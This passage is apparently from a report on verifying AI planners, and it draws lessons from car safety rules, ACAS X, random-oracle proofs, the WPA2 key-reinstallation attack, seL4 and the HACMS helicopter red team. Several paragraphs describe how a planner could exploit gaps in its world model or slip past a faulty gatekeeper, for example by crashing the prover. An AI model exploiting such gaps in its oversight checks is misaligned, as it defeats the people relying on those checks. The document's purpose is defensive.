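The choice of assumed top speed matters a great deal for pedestrians. The research reviewed for the standard gives top speeds from 1.8 m/s, for people walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, for someone running across a junction. A person 5 m from a car's path would need 2.8 s to reach it at the lower speed and 0.4 s at the higher one. A car that takes half a second to respond could not begin to brake in 0.4 s. Planning for 12.4 m/s would therefore bring city traffic to a halt, but planning for 1.8 m/s would ignore everyone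 who runs. Under the standard's definition, developers still have to agree on how often people run into the road, and data can help them do so.

According to the web page of the group that wrote it (IEEE, *WG*), the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group has since added IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing and validating the numbers, and IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment to the standard.

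### Why simple models work here

Both systems have a narrow task that depends on few quantities. The car-following rule needs two speeds, a distance and four limits, so anyone can recheck it by hand. ACAS X needs a computer, but it chooses its advice from fewer than 20 options, all of which pilots know how to carry out. A planner with so few options is far less able to exploit gaps in its model than one that can propose any action. Both systems also measure the situation repeatedly and look ahead less than a minute, so errors in the model have little time to grow.

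The designers used experience to decide which quantities to include. The ACAS X team had decades of TCAS records from airliners and could replay more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had warned the pilots. But the old system's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 100 million flight hours. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that ACAS X does no worse, airlines would need about 300 million flight hours without a collision. Until then, the rest of the evidence has to come from simulations and proofs. For RSS, there are good measurements of braking but much less data on rare behaviour, such as someone running into the road.

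Each system also has a fallback, but neither fallback always works. In about 2% of the states that Jeannin and colleagues checked, no advice was provably safe, even if it could be changed later. Air traffic control should keep aircraft out of most of those states, and ACAS X is itself a backup for when controllers fail to do so. A car usually has no such outer layer of protection. Its fallback is to brake, but the car behind may then hit it. Suppose another car follows it at 20 m, half the safe distance in the example. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s² and the second at only 4 m/s², the second car hits it at almost 13 m/s. The IEEE standard therefore also calls for developers to state how slowly the driver behind may respond and how weakly that driver may brake.

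## Security proofs and verified software

Computer security is the closest precedent for verifying a capable planner, because attackers may spend years looking for whatever the designers left out of their model. A planner's search can exploit the same kind of gap, even without any intent to do harm. By contrast, a traffic model can leave out most of what a malicious person might try, since drivers who cut in or brake hard rarely want a collision.

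### A hash function treated as random

A *hash function* is a program that turns an input of any length into a short string of bits, often 256. Many schemes for signing and encrypting messages use one. The output looks random, but it is very hard to prove anything useful about a particular hash function. Cryptographers therefore often prove their schemes secure in the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with an imaginary box. The box picks a random answer for each new input and gives the same answer if that input is repeated. Everyone, including the attacker, can send it inputs, but nobody can look inside.

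A typical proof shows that any attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of forging a signature in this model. Engineers then build the scheme with a real hash function. They know the model is false, because a table of random answers to all 256-bit inputs would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, whereas a real hash function is a short program. The model is also unsound in the sense used for the cart's brakes, since real attackers can read that program, which attackers in the model can't do.

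Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that this difference can make a scheme insecure in practice even though it is proven secure in the model. They begin with a deliberately bad scheme whose designers plan to use a certain hash function f. The scheme reveals its secret whenever the box's answer to a message m equals f(m). In the model, a random 256-bit answer matches f(m) with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the scheme is secure. When f replaces the box, the answer always equals f(m), so every message reveals the secret.

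The designers could avoid this by fixing the scheme first and then choosing the hash function at random from a large family. The paper's main result is that this doesn't help either. In simplified form, the attacker's message is now the description s of a program f_s. The scheme runs that program on its own description and reveals the secret if

box(s) = f_s(s).

In the model, an attacker who tries q descriptions succeeds with probability at most q/2²⁵⁶, which is negligible even after 2⁸⁰ attempts. But any real function that replaces the box has a public description, and the attacker can make the two sides equal by sending it. (The full construction uses short proofs about long computations, so the scheme never has to run an arbitrarily slow program.) The scheme is therefore secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function.

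### The defence that such schemes are artificial

No sensible designer would build a scheme that gives away its secret on request. Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural". They showed how to add the same fault to practically any scheme, but did not claim that any published scheme had it.

They disagreed about what followed and wrote separate conclusions. Ran Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. A security proof normally shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a well-studied hard problem, but a proof in this model no longer shows that once a real hash function is used. Oded Goldreich accepted the model only as a sanity check, for rejecting schemes that fail in it. Goldreich held that passing is no evidence of security, and advised against publishing such proofs while people misunderstood them. Shai Halevi considered the model a very useful engineering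 tool, because a proof in it rules out every attack that would also work against a random box. Halevi preferred standards with such proofs to standards without them, but was uneasy that no theory explained why the method worked so well. One possible explanation was that attacks existed but were harder to find, which would become less likely with each year that nobody found one.

For a long time, experience favoured Halevi. After about two decades, Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, argued that there was no evidence that a protocol has a real weakness just because its proof needs a random oracle. They also gave several examples of designers who avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original protocols lacked. As with masonry arches, a more accurate premise did not guarantee a safer design.

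In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard use of the *Fiat–Shamir* method. The method starts with an exchange in which one computer proves to another that a long computation gave a certain result. The checker sends random questions, and a prover with a false result would almost certainly fail to answer one of them. Fiat–Shamir removes the exchange by having the prover calculate each question from a hash of the proof so far, then publish everything as a single certificate. This is secure in the random oracle model because the prover can't predict the questions.

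Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) presents the result as an example of how ideal models can make people confident in insecure schemes. For any real hash function, the three cryptographers can construct a program for which the checker will accept a dishonest prover's certificate of a false claim. The program contains the hash function, so it can compute the checker's questions in advance. No program could do this in the ideal model, which replaces the hash function with a random box that has no code to copy. They also showed that any program can be rewritten, without changing its outputs, so that the checker accepts false claims about it.

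The earlier counterexamples required a scheme designed to fail. This one works against a widely studied type of proof system, and only the program is artificial. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* still calls the situation "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks, but grants that the result rules out general proofs of the method's security. That view is fair when honest people write the programs, but an attacker who can supply a program can make it as artificial as necessary. A planner's search can also include contrived plans, so a flaw in its world model matters even if only such a plan would exploit it.

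### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This *four-way handshake* confirms that both know a shared secret and gives them a new encryption key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005, and nobody found an attack for more than a decade, until Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens did.

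WPA2 encrypts each piece of data by combining it with a string of bits that depends on the key and on a counter. The counter must never repeat under the same key. Let ⊕ compare two strings bit by bit and give 1 wherever they differ. If a device encrypts two messages m₁ and m₂ with the same string k, an eavesdropper can calculate

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

If a device encrypts two messages with the same string k, combining the ciphertexts cancels k out, so anyone who knows or guesses one message can read the other. Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the counter that determines the strings, and the device then encrypted new data with old strings.

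The 2005 proof correctly concluded that the negotiated key stays secret, and the attack did not reveal that key. The model described how the two sides agree on a key, but not when or how often a device should install it, so nobody could have used the model's terms to forbid this failure. The mistake was to assume that the data would be secret because the key was. Ten years without an attack seemed to support that assumption, but they were no evidence about a step that the proof had left out.

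### What seL4's proof assumes

Proofs about software can cover much more than a protocol's messages. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and how they exchange messages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) explains that seL4's main proof shows that the specification covers everything the kernel's 10,000 lines of C code can do, which makes it a sound over-approximation of the code. Further proofs show that no program can change or read another program's data without permission.

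The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
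- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak.

Only the proof of confidentiality needs the last assumption. The developers state that they know it is false, which makes it an idealization in the strict sense. They therefore weaken the conclusion, claiming only that secrets do not leak through any channel *visible in the model*.

The most important missing channel is time. Two programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory. If a secret determines which data the first program loads, those data may displace some of the second program's data from the cache. The second program can then measure which of its own reads have become slower and infer something about the secret. This breaks no rule in the model, because the second program never reads the first program's memory. The paper on the information-flow proof, *seL4 from general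 purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, states that the formal model excludes such fine-grained timing. *Time Protection* (2018) describes separating programs' memory as a solved problem, largely because of seL4, but separating them in time as unsolved. It cites attacks that extracted encryption keys from programs running on other processor cores.

An explicit list of assumptions lets people work on removing them. The original seL4 proofs assumed that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for seL4, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The developers advise people to worry about the remaining assumptions rather than the proof, because the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

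### A helicopter under attack

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a *red team* of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or fly it wherever they liked.

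Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software in stages. They first ran all the old software on seL4, which added no security by itself. Next, they split it into isolated partitions with narrow connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts in a programming language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed on an ordinary Linux system in its own partition. The engineers expected that system to have vulnerabilities, so they designed the other partitions to remain safe even if an attacker took over the camera partition.

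According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had all the code and documentation and spent six weeks trying to break into the new version, but failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera partition, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was flying with people on board, and could not affect the flight. Visitors to the hacking conference DEF CON later also failed to hack the programme's small quadcopter.

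This is strong evidence, but hard to quantify. A thousand failed attacks don't limit the estimated failure rate the way a thousand clean brake tests would, because later stops resemble the tests, while a cleverer attacker might succeed on the first attempt. The red team's failure was much more informative because they were given the code and a foothold inside the system, so they didn't need luck to get that far.

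Klein and colleagues write that their tools do not yet provide an overall proof of the system's security, and that the link between the proven parts and the analysis of the whole remains informal. Their analysis of the quadcopter also assumes strong cryptography and excludes radio jamming. Some descriptions overstate the result. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer, a researcher on the project, says they have proofs that their systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker".

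*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the programme also did not consider commands that look harmless but cause the vehicle to fail. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the proven properties include that the vehicle rejects unauthenticated messages and that it acts on authenticated ones. The second property ensures that the vehicle carries out a dangerous command if an authorised operator sends one, by mistake or on purpose.

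### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to learn where verified software fails. Each prototype runs on several computers and has to keep their data consistent even when messages are lost, and two must also do so when machines crash. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found 16 bugs.

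| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it received only part of one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program was correct if the prover had crashed |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

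The bottom row is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to program. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. Total bug counts aren't comparable, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. For example, Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In Verdi, code generated from a verified function ran out of one kind of memory and crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not account for memory use, in effect treating memory as infinite. Norton warned about this kind of limit, which is harmless until the finite size matters.

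The errors in specifications and tools did not make the existing programs misbehave, but they could have let faulty programs pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee this property, but users who expected it would have been unprotected.

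The faulty IronFleet tool read only the first message in the prover's output and missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed, so it accepted even a program that asserted something false. A similar bug in a gatekeeper for AI could let through every plan, and a planner that happened to crash the prover would score very well.

Verified code is still better protected than ordinary code. A proven property fails in it only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching error that hides it. The unverified connecting code lacks this double protection. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code the proofs take for granted, and they built a set of tests that catches 13 of the 16 bugs. One of their methods, breaking a program on purpose to see whether verification fails, would also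 suit world models. The builders of a gatekeeper could submit plans they know to be dangerous and investigate every one that passes.

### Repairing the model after a failure

Security researchers usually respond to a successful attack by adding it to the model. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to an attack on Wi-Fi, but a year later they found new variants that bypassed the countermeasures, which they then had to improve. Other researchers then built a formal model of WPA2 that allows a counter value to repeat. The attacks appear in this model when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the countermeasures keep the keys secret, about 15 years after the first proof.

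Some gaps, such as timing, are harder to close. Researchers have begun to include timing in seL4's proofs, but none of the common processors they examined had instructions to clear all the state that programs share. On such hardware, the operating system cannot close every timing channel.

This cycle has made the models much better, and it is acceptable when a failure is survivable, someone notices it, and engineers can replace the faulty part in time. Wi-Fi mostly met these conditions because manufacturers could update their devices, though updates could not restore the secrecy of messages that eavesdroppers had already read. An AI system whose first serious failure could be irreversible does not meet them, because people might learn what the model lacked too late to use the information.

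Developers can try to expose failures earlier through deliberate attacks, like those in ARIA's cybersecurity projects, but these may also miss some omissions. The gap in the handshake went unnoticed for 12 years, even though the protocol is far simpler than most of what an AI system would have to model. Developers therefore can't rely mainly on repairs after failure when the stakes are this high.

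The helicopter's engineers offer a better precedent. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the camera software and limited what that attacker could reach, rather than relying on finding every vulnerability in the software. The designers of a gatekeeper could likewise assume that the planner has found a gap in the world model, and limit how much damage an approved plan can do before people notice and stop it.
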